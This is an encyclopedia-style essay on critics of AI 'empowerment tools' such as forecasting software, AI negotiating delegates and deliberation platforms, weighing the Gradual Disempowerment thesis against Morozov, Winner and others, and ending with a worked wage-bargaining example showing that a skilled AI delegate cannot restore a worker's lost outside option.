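# The Techno-Solutionism Critique of AI Empowerment Tools

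## What the tools agenda proposes and what its critics dispute

The techno-solutionism critique of AI empowerment tools is part of a dispute about how people can keep their influence over an economy and a state that increasingly run on artificial intelligence. Some researchers, many of them in AI safety, want to build empowerment tools, which are technologies that help people understand, decide, coordinate or bargain better. Examples include forecasting software, AI systems that negotiate for a person, and platforms on which thousands of citizens can deliberate. Critics answer that people lose influence mostly because others own what they depend on or write the rules they live under, and that better software does not change who owns these things or writes the rules. Much of this criticism predates these AI systems and is about nuclear reactors, the internet or online university courses, so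 it is an open question which of the arguments apply to AI.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The tools respond to a fear of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work and consent on which these depend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that large institutions serve ordinary people, however badly, for two reasons. First, people exert deliberate control by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Second, companies, armies and tax offices have so far needed people to run them and pay for them, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues call the first kind of influence explicit and the second implicit, and they suggest that implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody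 has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that the paper describes as stable for over a century. People influence what the economy produces by spending money, which they mostly earn by working. Once AI does that work for less, they lose their wages and the influence that came with them. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has reasons to educate them and listen to them, and it would have fewer if it were funded by taxes on AI profits. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil money, tend to respond less to what their citizens need for much the same reason. If AI also lets the security services spot unrest before it starts, protest stops working as a check on the government.

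Explicit control weakens too, so the forecast covers more than jobs. A strike puts pressure on an employer who cannot replace the strikers. A boycott requires customers with money to withhold, and an election changes little if the winners cannot direct the AI systems that carry out policy. People might keep all their current formal rights but find that exercising them has less and less effect.

No one has to plan any of this. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure food, land and energy. The case rests on mechanisms and on partial analogies such as the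 rentier state. No economy has ever run without human labour, so nobody can check the last steps of the argument against history. The earlier steps are easier to accept, because people have long observed that rulers have less reason to listen to those they no longer need.

### What the builders want to build

Kulveit and colleagues group their remedies into four kinds: measuring disempowerment, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and researching how a civilisation of humans and machines could keep serving its humans. The tools agenda grows out of the third group. There they propose AI delegates, systems that negotiate, vote or argue on a person's behalf, and hope that these could be faithful to their owners and still fast enough to survive the competition that pushes slower humans out. They also propose forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets,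 in which people bet on what would follow if a government or company took a given decision, along with tools for collective cooperation and bargaining, and democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust. Some proposals in this group are not tools, such as requiring AI systems to produce work people can understand, or the open-ended aim of making institutions "more robust to human obsolescence".

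The paper also proposes laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI from acting autonomously in certain domains or restrict its ownership of assets. It recommends progressive taxes on AI revenue, to redistribute income and subsidise human participation, and cultural norms against giving AI too much autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Each one gives up some of the value that AI could produce, so firms have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. They also worry that redistribution gives the state leverage over people who live on its payments.

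These entries are all too short to build from. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers designs in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It thanks two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and Deger Turan, for their input. The proposals fall into five clusters. One contains tools for judging what is trustworthy, for example by tracing where a claim came from or flagging misleading rhetoric. Another contains personal assistants that warn people before they do something they will regret. The other three cover awareness of what is going on in the world, coordination within and between groups, and ways to verify that others keep their agreements without exposing their secrets.

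The strategic awareness instalment of Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes in detail a tool for "ambient superforecasting" (a superforecaster is someone with an unusually good record of predicting events). The user types a vague question into a search box, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool turns it into several precise questions whose answers can later be checked, and the user perhaps chooses those closest to what she meant. For each one, a forecasting model looks up how often comparable things happened in the past, searches for other relevant information, possibly including the user's private data, and estimates probabilities. The user then gets a summary of the results and an explanation of how the precise questions might differ from the one she had in mind. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but says that their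 calibration (whether events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time) is inconsistent and that past cases help least with some of the questions that matter most.

The same instalment also sketches a tool for "automated OSINT", or open-source intelligence, which is what analysts can work out from public material. This work takes so much time and money that large organisations and state intelligence agencies often know more than everybody else. In the sketch, a reader clicks on a statement or an action in a news story. An analysis engine compares the story with a database of hard facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved, and draws new inferences. A summariser then cuts the result to about a page, covering what the actor plausibly stands to gain, what the move suggests about things the public cannot see, and which facts matter. Forethought concedes that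 this analysis would be most valuable where people hide the most, and that the tool itself would give them a reason to be selective about what they reveal.

Both tools produce knowledge. It is useful to learn that a ministry is protecting itself, but the ministry will carry on unless somebody can make it stop. Forethought's answer is that when many people have similar analyses at once, it becomes much harder to manipulate the story or profit from other people's ignorance. That is plausible, though it assumes that the manipulator still needs to be believed. Other sketches go beyond informing people. In automated negotiation, for example, AI systems acting for each party look for a deal through a neutral mediating system, which can consider every party's confidential information.

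### A race between two kinds of AI

Much of the agenda's urgency comes from speed. AI that displaces people arrives through ordinary commerce because firms profit from it. AI that increases human agency may therefore have to reach people before displacement removes institutions' reasons to listen to them. Forethought argues that disempowerment is very hard to notice and stop without awareness, and hopes that automated analysis would let people keep pace with faster change. Timing also matters in Kulveit and colleagues' account, since a population that still works and pays taxes can bind its institutions in ways it may not be able to later.

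The two kinds of AI are harder to tell apart than the picture of a race suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats how to distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence as an unsolved research question. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI may make mass deliberation easier, but that people have to do the reflecting, justify their views to each other and change their own minds. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) offers a way to measure the difference in AI assistants, using diagnostic tests of how far an assistant supports human agency. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment.

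*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, raises a possible problem for any such line. Before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but what they produce drifts away from what people working without AI would have valued, then the tool that helped its user was also an early stage of displacement. The AI delegate is the clearest example, because it extends the number of negotiations and votes a person can take part in by acting in that person's place.

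### Where the critics' vocabulary comes from

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined "technological fix" in 1965 as a recommendation. It means solving a social problem by technology with little change in social behaviour. According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, he had to work hard to convince his audiences, and himself, that the idea was sound. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, also counted technologies that make the problem easier to resolve. He reasoned that technological problems take fewer decisions to solve than social ones, which require persuading very many people to behave differently. Roosevelt, for example, had to decide only once to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg's favourite new example was the intra-uterine device, which takes motivation once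 rather than every day, as the contraceptive pill does. He also liked safer cars, because they save lives without requiring people to drive better.

Weinberg conceded more than the later use of his phrase suggests. He wrote that such fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and to replace one social problem with another. Technology would never replace social engineering, by which he meant changing behaviour through law, education and persuasion, but it would give the social engineer more options and more time. He also doubted that anybody would have worried so much about an energy shortage if nuclear power had not already been there as a neat solution, an observation that an opponent could have used against him.

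Evgeny Morozov made a similar criticism half a century later in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), excerpted in Policy Options. Morozov, a writer on technology who has since applied the criticism to AI, took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning. He used it for the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. The form most relevant to this dispute is treating a political or social conflict as a technical problem that the right tool would solve. He objects more to how the problem is defined than to the quality of the solution. Online courses with essays marked by fellow students, for example, may be adequate if education means passing on facts but not if it means learning to think critically, and a university short of money may well buy them anyway. He adds that some of the inefficiency and ambiguity that engineers want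 to remove from politics is useful.

Neither term fits the tools agenda exactly. Weinberg's fixes bypass people's choices, while a deliberation platform works only if people use it to make choices. Critics therefore have to question the agenda's diagnosis of why people are losing influence. If the cause is that people cannot see what is happening, cannot agree or cannot keep up, better tools address it. If the cause is that nobody needs them any longer, the problem is bargaining power, which depends on what each side would lose without a deal, and it is much less clear how a forecast would help. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains both diagnoses, but its central argument is about people no longer being needed, and the tools it recommends mostly help people see what is happening, agree and keep up.

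### Three claims and the evidence they need

For this disagreement, whether a tool shifts power is a better test than the usual measures, such as how many people use it or how accurate it is. Power shifts when a group becomes better able to get an outcome from a party that could previously refuse it. Suppose tenants learn from a forecasting tool that their landlord will probably sell the building. They can plan better, but the landlord can still refuse them everything he could before. If he then signs a long lease that he turned down last year, power may have shifted, and one can ask how much the tool contributed and whether the tenants could repeat the result.

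This test covers only part of disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Bales that distinguishes between domination (AI systems exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to get what is worth having) and disenfranchisement (AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future). Disenfranchisement could happen without anyone being refused anything, and a search for shifts of power would miss it.

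Critics of the tools tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. These claims roughly match three arguments that the social theorist Albert Hirschman found among opponents of reform, who say it will achieve nothing, endanger something already won, or make matters worse. Morozov sorts his own objections under Hirschman's headings, although he denies that he is arguing for inaction.

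The mildest criticism is that tools are insufficient. Hardly anyone disputes that tools alone will not be enough. Weinberg granted it in 1966, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A stronger version, that tools add next to nothing until law or ownership changes, is worth arguing about. Evidence for it would be a series of tools that worked as designed, with wide use and real agreement among the participants, while the party with the power to refuse kept refusing. A clear case in which the other side gave way after a group took up a tool, with law and ownership unchanged, would weaken it. Such cases are hard to interpret because groups that take up tools early are often already well organised, so one would need a similar group without the tool for comparison.

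Critics claim that tools distract from reform by diverting money, attention and political pressure, which could be true even of a tool that works very well. Morozov argues that a quick fix promises cheaper and faster results and so drains support from more demanding projects. Evidence for this would include a reform that lost its backing when the tool appeared, or officials who cite the tool as their reason for shelving a law. The claim is weaker if the reform was unlikely to happen anyway, or if people who met through the tool went on to demand the reform. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) recommends AI tools for citizen consultation, but also recounts how a French government struggling with a popular revolt organised a "Grand National Debate" to channel the energy of the revolt "and perhaps contain it". Whether the debate did contain it is unclear, because nobody could observe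 what the protesters would have won without the debate.

The last claim, that tools strengthen those who are already powerful, is the most serious for the agenda because, if true, it is a reason not to build them. It has some support from the builders. Forethought expects the first users of its awareness tools to be mainly governments, companies and other organisations, and warns that if more computing keeps producing better foresight, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some earlier tools of communication and government strengthened democratic life, while others brought new concentrations of power. Testing the claim requires comparing who has access, how much better the expensive version is, and whether the gap between the strong and the weak party grew or shrank. Evidence that everybody became more capable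 would not be enough, because the weak party could still have lost power relative to the strong one. Forethought's best guess is that its tools would do good on balance, especially if access is broad, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting.

Critics cannot consistently claim that a tool has no effect on power and that it entrenches the powerful, unless its effect depends on who uses it. A forecast, for example, is very useful to a ministry that can act on it but of little use to a citizen who cannot.

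The force of the critique also depends on what else the tool builders propose. The simple charge of distraction does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who propose regulation, taxation and norms alongside tools. A critic can still object to their word "stopgaps". They use it because they expect companies to work around whatever costs them money, but an AI delegate that won better terms from a company would cost it money too. Forethought's series is more exposed to the charge because it contains only tools, and the obstacles it discusses are mostly matters of adoption, trust and misuse. Its promises are modest, though, and Forethought allows that deep disagreements about values may remain and that the challenges might prove insurmountable. Forethought could also plead a division of labour, since people who can design forecasting software are not necessarily the people to draft a tax law.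 Weinberg argued much the same in 1966, when he urged the American government to put its laboratories to work on social problems because they were the resource it had most readily available.

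## How calling it a tool problem leaves politics out

The critics' first mechanism starts with how people describe a problem, before anyone writes software. Suppose a hospital cannot hire enough nurses. The nurses say that the pay is too low and the shifts are too long, and the owners do not want to spend more. Their interests conflict because money for the nurses has to come out of somebody else's share. Then a consultant describes the shortage differently, saying that nurses spend hours answering questions a machine could answer. This is true, and the obvious remedy is a chatbot. The hospital commissions one, gives it a budget and a manager, and counts how many questions it handles. A year later, the meetings are about the chatbot's error rate, and higher pay is no longer on the agenda, although nobody decided against it.

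The hospital example is hypothetical, but Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak describe the same pattern in *The AI We Deserve*, a December 2024 forum in the magazine Boston Review. Myers West and Kak lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They accuse AI firms of narrowing old problems to fit products they already have, such as classroom apps for a shortage of teachers and medical chatbots in place of nurses.

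None of these steps requires bad faith. Once people treat the shortage as a lack of information, they turn to engineers, who propose what engineers can deliver. Funders support the tool because they can see what they are buying. Unlike a pay dispute, it has a specification, a price and a launch date. The tool then gets the attention too, because the people funded to work on it report on it. The last step, in which people stop asking who benefits, is the least certain. The chatbot may have crowded out the nurses' demand, or the nurses may never have had enough power to keep that demand on the agenda. This account explains most in cases where someone was already pressing the question of who benefits when the tool arrived.

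In her response in the same Boston Review forum, Wendy Liu, a writer and former software engineer, suggests that AI's promoters prefer to assume that everybody wants the same things, and that AI will deliver them sooner, because settling disputes between people with different values is unpleasant. She is criticizing investors such as Marc Andreessen, who have little in common with people building deliberation platforms, but her question about whether humanity wants one thing applies to any proposal to help humanity coordinate.

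Sometimes the technical description is correct. Two companies may both want a deal and fail to find it because neither will reveal its costs, and the neutral mediating system in Forethought's sketches would help them both. A rough test of whether information is the problem is whether the dispute would end if everyone involved knew everything relevant. The dispute at the hospital might continue, because the owners may already know exactly how tired their nurses are.

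### Information, knowledge and power

Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, attacked an earlier version of this hope in "Mythinformation", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). Enthusiasts for personal computers expected them to make society more equal. Winner broke that expectation into a chain of assumptions: people lack information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and so wider access to information spreads power. He thought these links failed, because a person can have plenty of information without understanding it, or understand it without having the means to act on it. Large companies, bureaucracies and armed forces were best placed to exploit computers because they already had staff, money and authority. He compared someone with a home computer facing the National Security Agency to a hang-glider pilot, who can fly but is no match for the US Air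 Force.

AI repairs the link between information and knowledge. A home computer in 1986 could fetch a document, but its owner had to make sense of it. Analysis tools like Forethought's would also interpret the document. They would do much less for the link between knowledge and power, which Winner cared about most.

Winner's earlier essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), explains why the technical description is so attractive. Winner observed that people often accept drastic changes in how they live for the sake of a new technology, when they would resist similar changes proposed on political grounds. He added that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before equipment, investment and habit fix it in place, so innovations resemble laws that bind later generations. Critics quote this as a warning, but it is also an argument for building early, since people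 who refuse to design AI tools leave these lawlike decisions to those who do.

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, builds on both observations in *Innovation amnesia*. He uses the term for when an apparently new technology leads people to disregard existing customs, laws and infrastructure. His opening case is the ride-hailing company Lyft. Its co-founder Logan Green had seen drivers in southern Africa pick up hitchhikers for a small fee, and he wanted to bring the practice home to California, where the law restricted hitchhiking and official policy favoured heavily regulated taxis. So he created an app. Lyft, Uber and their imitators then spread across the United States by bypassing the rules on taxis, hitchhiking and employment.

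Schneider finds the same forgetting in privacy and competition law. American telephone companies generally cannot use the content of calls to sell targeted advertising, but internet companies grew very large by doing much the same with their users' communications. Regulators used to judging monopolies by consumer prices overlooked platforms that charged consumers little or nothing. Because concentrated private wealth funds many innovations, Schneider expects people to forget mainly the institutions that give the less powerful some collective strength.

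This is worse than what happened to the nurses, because the ride-hailing apps took away protections that people doing similar work already had, while the chatbot crowded out a demand for something new. An AI delegate might also weaken existing protections. Unions and lawyers owe legal duties to the people they represent, and a company could try to escape those duties by selling its wage-negotiating agent as an ordinary consumer app. That extension is speculative, since Schneider's main cases are profit-seeking companies and most of the tools agenda comes from people with other motives.

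Schneider acknowledges that the California taxi systems the apps pushed aside were expensive and inefficient, and that innovation may look like the only route to reform when politics has stalled. He wants the people affected to notice such moments and use them for their own ends.

### Politics first, technology second

Evgeny Morozov's opening essay for the forum in the Fall issue of Boston Review (2024) applies the framing argument to the whole field of AI. He divides AI's critics into realists, who accept the technology and want democratic oversight of it, and refuseniks, who think its military and colonial origins have ruined it. He argues that both groups treat the existing kind of AI as the only possible kind, and he asks what public-spirited computing might have emerged without the Cold War's influence.

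In Morozov's history, the institutions that funded early AI research defined the problems it would solve. Early programs such as the General Problem Solver of 1957 worked only with clear goals and stable rules, which suited the companies, government agencies and armed forces paying for the research. Morozov calls these funders the "Efficiency Lobby". They wanted smoother operations and tighter control from above, and no comparable lobby represented citizens. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said the field would have grown much more slowly if it had needed to persuade scientists from other disciplines on advisory committees.

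One of Morozov's examples resembles the tools that interest AI safety researchers. In the 1980s the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, gave up on imitating human intelligence and designed the Coordinator, a program to support it. Employees labelled each message as a request, a promise or an order, so that colleagues knew how to respond and could track what was outstanding. Critics complained that it gave managers more power. Winograd replies in the forum that he and Flores meant it to help people make their commitments to each other explicit. Both can be right, because a record of employees' commitments is most useful to managers, who can punish employees for breaking them.

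Morozov approves of some tools. His models are Latin American projects of the early 1970s, including Cybersyn, with which Salvador Allende's government in Chile hoped to help workers manage the industries they now owned. An operations room was to give them statistics and visualisations for decisions about their companies and the national economy. He also approves of participatory budgeting software that shows citizens the consequences of different spending plans and lets them choose. In these cases, he argues, people defined the problem in political terms before turning to technology, and technology will not set anyone free without a radical political project. Chile had such a project, but a coup ended it. Morozov admits that such experiments failed tragically, so these examples of putting politics first cannot show that the approach works.

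Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, responds in the forum from a builder's perspective. Tang agrees that machines should connect people and help them govern themselves, but gives a different history. J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, used defence money to start some of the first computer science departments and the network that became the internet. During the Vietnam War, Congress barred the military from funding basic research. Licklider sympathised with the anti-war feeling behind the ban, but warned in 1979 that corporate monopolies would dominate networking if the government abandoned it. In Tang's account, a political victory over the military helped to produce the corporate control that Morozov deplores. This is the forum's best counterexample to the idea that radical politics will put technology to better use, though it also confirms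 that political decisions determined who controlled the internet.

Tang offers Asian examples of a more consensual approach, including India's Agri Stack, a publicly funded system that brought payments and public services to more than a hundred million farmers without bank accounts, and Japanese factories that taught line workers to understand and improve the whole production process. Morozov answers that India's digital infrastructure mainly serves Indian capitalists who would rather not pay Silicon Valley, and that the Japanese factories remained hierarchical and mostly authoritarian. A payment may leave a farmer much better off without giving the farmer any say over its size. Neither Tang nor Morozov says what farmers or line workers could then get from a lender, ministry or employer that had previously refused them.

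*Trust Issues* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) is mainly about who owns AI. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, see nothing wrong with solving problems and compare AI to an assistant that extends what its user can do. But they argue that nobody should give important work to an assistant they cannot trust, and that a handful of companies decide in secret how to train the leading models and which questions the models may answer. They want democratic governments and civil society to develop AI as public infrastructure, and point to BLOOM, a language model that a research collaboration built in 2022 with open data and public computers, and to SEA-LION, which Singapore's government built for Southeast Asian languages. The framing critique hardly applies to them, because they ask for both better tools and different owners. Winograd doubts that control by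 today's governments would be an improvement.

Myers West and Kak are more critical of such schemes. In their account, a few dominant firms have captured AI and also defined progress as ever larger models, which only they have the data and computers to build. A public programme that accepts this definition ends up helping them. The AI Now Institute's later report, *Artificial Power*, starts from the premise that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the hands of large technology companies. Myers West and Kak are equally doubtful about consulting affected teachers, nurses or tenants. Rules on auditing AI systems often treat such people as token voices, whose input companies can cite as proof of public support while they carry on as before. This argument is convincing where those consulted cannot refuse anything, but it does not show that consultation is worthless when they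 have a veto.

In his reply, Morozov denies that he asked anyone to renew their faith in technology, and says that imagining better uses for it changes nothing unless a political project takes them up. Winograd had asked what that project would be today, and Morozov proposes a national or regional programme of non-capitalist development that would differ from country to country. He admits that the United States is a hard case. Edward Ongweso Jr., a writer on technology and finance, makes more specific proposals in the forum, for taxing venture capital and creating a public investment authority. He thinks the project requires defeating Silicon Valley, Wall Street, the fossil fuel companies and the defence industry together, but he too says it is unclear how to do this.

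### Do socialists treat AI as a neutral instrument?

Morozov has since made a similar criticism of the left. According to The Ideas Letter, which published the exchange, he argued that socialists who hope to harness AI treat it as a neutral instrument that new owners can redirect, when in his view it shapes what people value and what they can do. If he is right, taking AI away from the companies would not be enough.

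The historian Aaron Benanav, whom Morozov had criticised, replied in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*. Morozov holds that nobody yet knows what AI is for and that people can find out only by open-ended experiment. Benanav responds that railways, electricity and the internet also began without clear uses, and that no experiment is free of politics, because whoever decides on investment favours some futures over others. He wants rival projects to compete for funding in institutions where people argue about which values should count. The scholar Leif Weatherby thinks both of them miss what AI already is. He argues that it embodies the drive to optimise that economics and computing developed together over a century, and that it most naturally replaces the work of chief executives and boards.

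Morozov's answer puts him closer to the builders than his 2024 essay did. He accuses Benanav of being preoccupied with "institutional plumbing" and says people must discover AI's purposes through practice, by taking it over as an infrastructure for collective experiments. He could reconcile this with his earlier view by saying politics has to secure room for people to experiment. But Benanav's objection would then apply to him as it does to any software team, because whoever pays for the computers will prefer some experiments to others.

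The charge of neutrality is more useful against the tools agenda than against Benanav. The agenda covers access to AI delegates at length, and Morozov's point suggests that it should also cover what constant use of one does to its owner. People who never argue their own case may lose the ability or the wish to do so. And if AI's natural place is the boardroom, as Weatherby suggests, giving everyone else a version of it does not obviously change who sits in the boardroom.

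### A forecast in which nobody fights back

While the forum's contributors were arguing about AI in general, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the gradual disempowerment forecast itself in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues alongside a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds both technologically determinist, by which he means that they treat technology as developing largely under its own momentum while society adjusts. He argues that their feedback loops are all positive, so that each loss of influence makes the next one easier. They leave out negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process.

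Jedlička then lists the processes that could produce such reactions. People respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. They often resist more strongly when they feel that something is threatening their freedom. Some organise, as screenwriters did in 2023 when they struck for protective rules on AI. Others, whose jobs and investments depend on AI, organise to defend it. Institutions also differ. The European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly, so he doubts that the same decline would occur everywhere.

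All this leads to what he calls a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might even prove false by alarming people into preventing it.

Jedlička is right that the forecast largely leaves out organised resistance, but including it would not necessarily make the risk smaller. If conflict is possible, the overall risk is the chance of disempowerment without a serious conflict plus the chance of disempowerment after one. Allowing for conflict makes a smooth decline less likely, but it lowers the total risk only if people who fight usually end up with more influence than people who do not. Jedlička offers no estimate of this, and concedes that some paths still end in the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.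 He also warns that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or set a society's course permanently.

Jedlička's examples leave the matter open. The Luddites of 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s organised, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, recalls in the forum how more than a hundred cloth workers attacked Rawfolds Mill and fled into the woods after a bloody defeat. The screenwriters did much better. According to Merchant, they won a three-year contract that let them decide how to use AI in their own writing. But they belonged to an unusually powerful union, and the studios still needed scripts.

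Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of Jedlička's sociology and reply that negative feedback has worked in the past because rulers and employers depended on the people who were angry with them. Gradual disempowerment would remove that dependence. On that view, the critique supports politics as a remedy mainly while people are still needed. The critique also gives no reason to expect resistance to arise unaided. Jedlička notes that mobilisation depends on ideas, organisation and political opportunity together, and tools could plausibly help with the first two.

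### Complements, feasibility and speed

The builders' most natural reply is that tools and reform are each more useful when people have both. Kulveit and colleagues list laws and taxes alongside their tools, and Schneier and Sanders want public ownership of the models. Morozov's own favourite cases fit this reply. Chile's workers had gained formal control of their industries, but they needed something like Cybersyn because people can own a factory without knowing how to run it. Citizens with power over a city budget use that power better if they can see what each option costs. A tool can also aid reform by showing scattered people that they share a grievance, so that they can campaign for a law that none of them would have sought alone.

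Several people on both sides accept some version of this. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the pursuit of autonomous AI concentrates power in an engineering elite, and favours systems that augment human cooperation. The AI critic Kate Crawford helped write it, as did E. Glen Weyl, who later wrote a book on collaborative technology with Tang. After the Boston Review forum, Morozov, Tang and Winograd debated in person before a packed hall at Stanford (ruth, *The AI We Deserve?*). In February 2026 the institute that Myers West and Kak lead published excerpts from an interview with Tang as *Democratization*, part of a series on the limits of current talk about AI and on alternatives to it. Two months later, in *A Good Enough Ancestor*, Tang told a Canadian Senate committee that the aim in office had been to make digital institutions worthy of people's trust,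 not just to make people trust technology.

So Tang does not fit the caricature of a builder who knows nothing about institutions. Whether a tool complements political work still has to be shown case by case, because the same platform can help a campaign or replace it. The token consultations that Myers West and Kak describe are substitutes, which companies use to avoid a change they would otherwise face more pressure to make. It would help to know whether the people who run a tool publish what its users demanded and what came of it, since an official who means to ignore the demands has reason not to publish either.

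Critics usually underestimate the feasibility argument for building tools. A small team can build a tool but cannot pass a law. Morozov, who cannot write code, made a language-learning app with ChatGPT in less than an afternoon, while overthrowing the Efficiency Lobby would take far longer. The critics' own remedies include breaking with capitalist development and defeating four industries at once, and they admit they do not know how to do this. These changes may never come, so a programmer whose other option was a job at an advertising company can reasonably ask what harm she does by building something useful in the meantime.

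This is a good answer for the programmer but a weaker one for whoever funds her. A foundation can move its money from software to lawyers or union organisers, so it has to compare how likely each is to change what people can obtain. The likelihood that a team will finish its app is little guide to this. A campaign for a law covering millions of workers may be a better use of the money, even if it will probably fail, than an app that is certain to be released but leaves its users no better off. The foundation could also support a less ambitious effort, such as winning a union contract, which covers one industry and needs no parliamentary majority.

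The argument from speed is that reform may come too late. Companies can put a new model to work within months, while a law has to get through drafting, lobbying, a vote and the courts. Schneider's cases show that firms can profit by moving faster than their regulators. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may lack the leverage to get even an excellent law enforced by the time it passes. A modest tool now could be more useful than a strong law later, particularly if it helps people win that law sooner. Builders can add Winner's observation that choices about a technology become difficult to change early on.

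Legislators can also act early, and an early law can settle a technical question for generations. Jedlička mentions the British Gauge Act of 1846, which ended an industrial conflict over the width of railway tracks. If people's leverage is shrinking, there is a case for using it to secure commitments that will still bind others once it is gone. Software is poorly suited to this when its owner can change the terms or switch it off, though laws and contracts can also weaken once nobody has the power to enforce them. The argument from speed therefore favours tools that help people win binding commitments while they can still strike, vote and withhold their money effectively. It gives much less support to tools that only keep their users better informed about what is happening to them.

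## Why better advocacy does not replace bargaining power

An AI delegate can bargain on someone's behalf and still fail to win a commitment, because a better argument does not necessarily make refusal worse for the other side. Suppose a bookkeeper's contract is up for renewal and she sends a delegate to ask for a raise. The delegate has pay figures for every comparable firm, never gets tired or embarrassed, and argues her case better than she could have. Her employer agrees with most of it but turns her down, because accounting software will soon do most of her job for less than she costs. The employer loses no more by refusing the delegate than by refusing her in person.

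A critic can accept everything the builders claim about how well delegates will negotiate and still object that skill and bargaining power are different. Skill gets a person a larger share of what a deal is worth to both sides, while bargaining power depends above all on what each side would lose without the deal. People confuse the two partly because those in strong positions can also afford good negotiators.

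### A wage bargain in numbers

Economists often describe a bargain with a formula that grew out of John Nash's work in the 1950s. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. A deal has to give both sides at least that much, and they divide whatever is left over. For a worker negotiating with an employer, the formula is:

Worker's payoff = worker's outside option + bargaining weight × (total value − worker's outside option − employer's outside option)

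The bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1, is the worker's share of the value left after both sides' outside options are subtracted from the total. Negotiating skill, patience and nerve all raise it. If the two outside options add up to at least the total value, nothing is left to divide and the worker gets only her outside option.

In a hypothetical example, a job produces 100 units of value. If they make no deal, the worker could earn 40 elsewhere and the employer could get 20 without her. That leaves 40 to divide. With a weight of 0.5, she gets half of that plus her outside option, or 60 in total. Then AI software becomes able to do much of the job, so the employer's option rises to 60. Other firms can buy the same software, so the worker's option falls to 10. She now gets 10 plus half of the remaining 30, or 25, although she negotiates as well as before.

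| Situation | Worker's option | Employer's option | Weight | Left to divide | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| After AI | 10 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 25 |
| After AI, with a delegate | 10 | 60 | 0.7 | 30 | 31 |
| After AI, with a dividend | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 10 | 35 |
| After AI, with joint withdrawal of labour | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Near-full automation, with a delegate | 10 | 90 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 |
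| Near-full automation, with a dividend | 30 | 90 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |

A delegate that raises her weight to 0.7 gets her 31, which is worth having. But no delegate could get her back to 60, because even one that captured everything there was to divide, with a weight of 1, would bring her only to 40.

Workers who stop work together weaken the employer's alternative to a deal. If only one worker leaves, the employer can rely on her colleagues as well as the software, but if they all stop, it has only the software, and the value of its alternative falls to 40. The worker then gets 35, even though she negotiates no better than before.

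The dividend is a public payment that raises what she has without the job from 10 to 30, and it also brings her wage to 35. The total stays at 100 because the example assumes she loses the payment when she takes the job, as she would unemployment benefit. If she kept it on top of her wage, she would have 45, but her employer would still be paying her only 25. A payment she keeps makes her better off without raising her wage, unless being able to pay the rent lets her hold out for longer.

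The delegate's contribution depends on how much there is to divide. It adds 6 units when she bargains alone, 10 if the workers also withdraw their labour together, and only 2 if she has the dividend. In this example, builders are right that tools and organisation complement each other. But once the employer's option reaches 90, nothing is left to divide, and the delegate adds nothing, however skilful it is. The dividend still leaves her with 30, because it does not depend on the employer wanting anything from her.

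The formula assumes that both sides know these numbers, but an employer may exaggerate how easily it could manage without someone. A delegate that recognized the exaggeration could get her considerably more. This helps people who have underestimated their bargaining power, but the benefit ends once they know how much they have, and some would learn that the employer was telling the truth.

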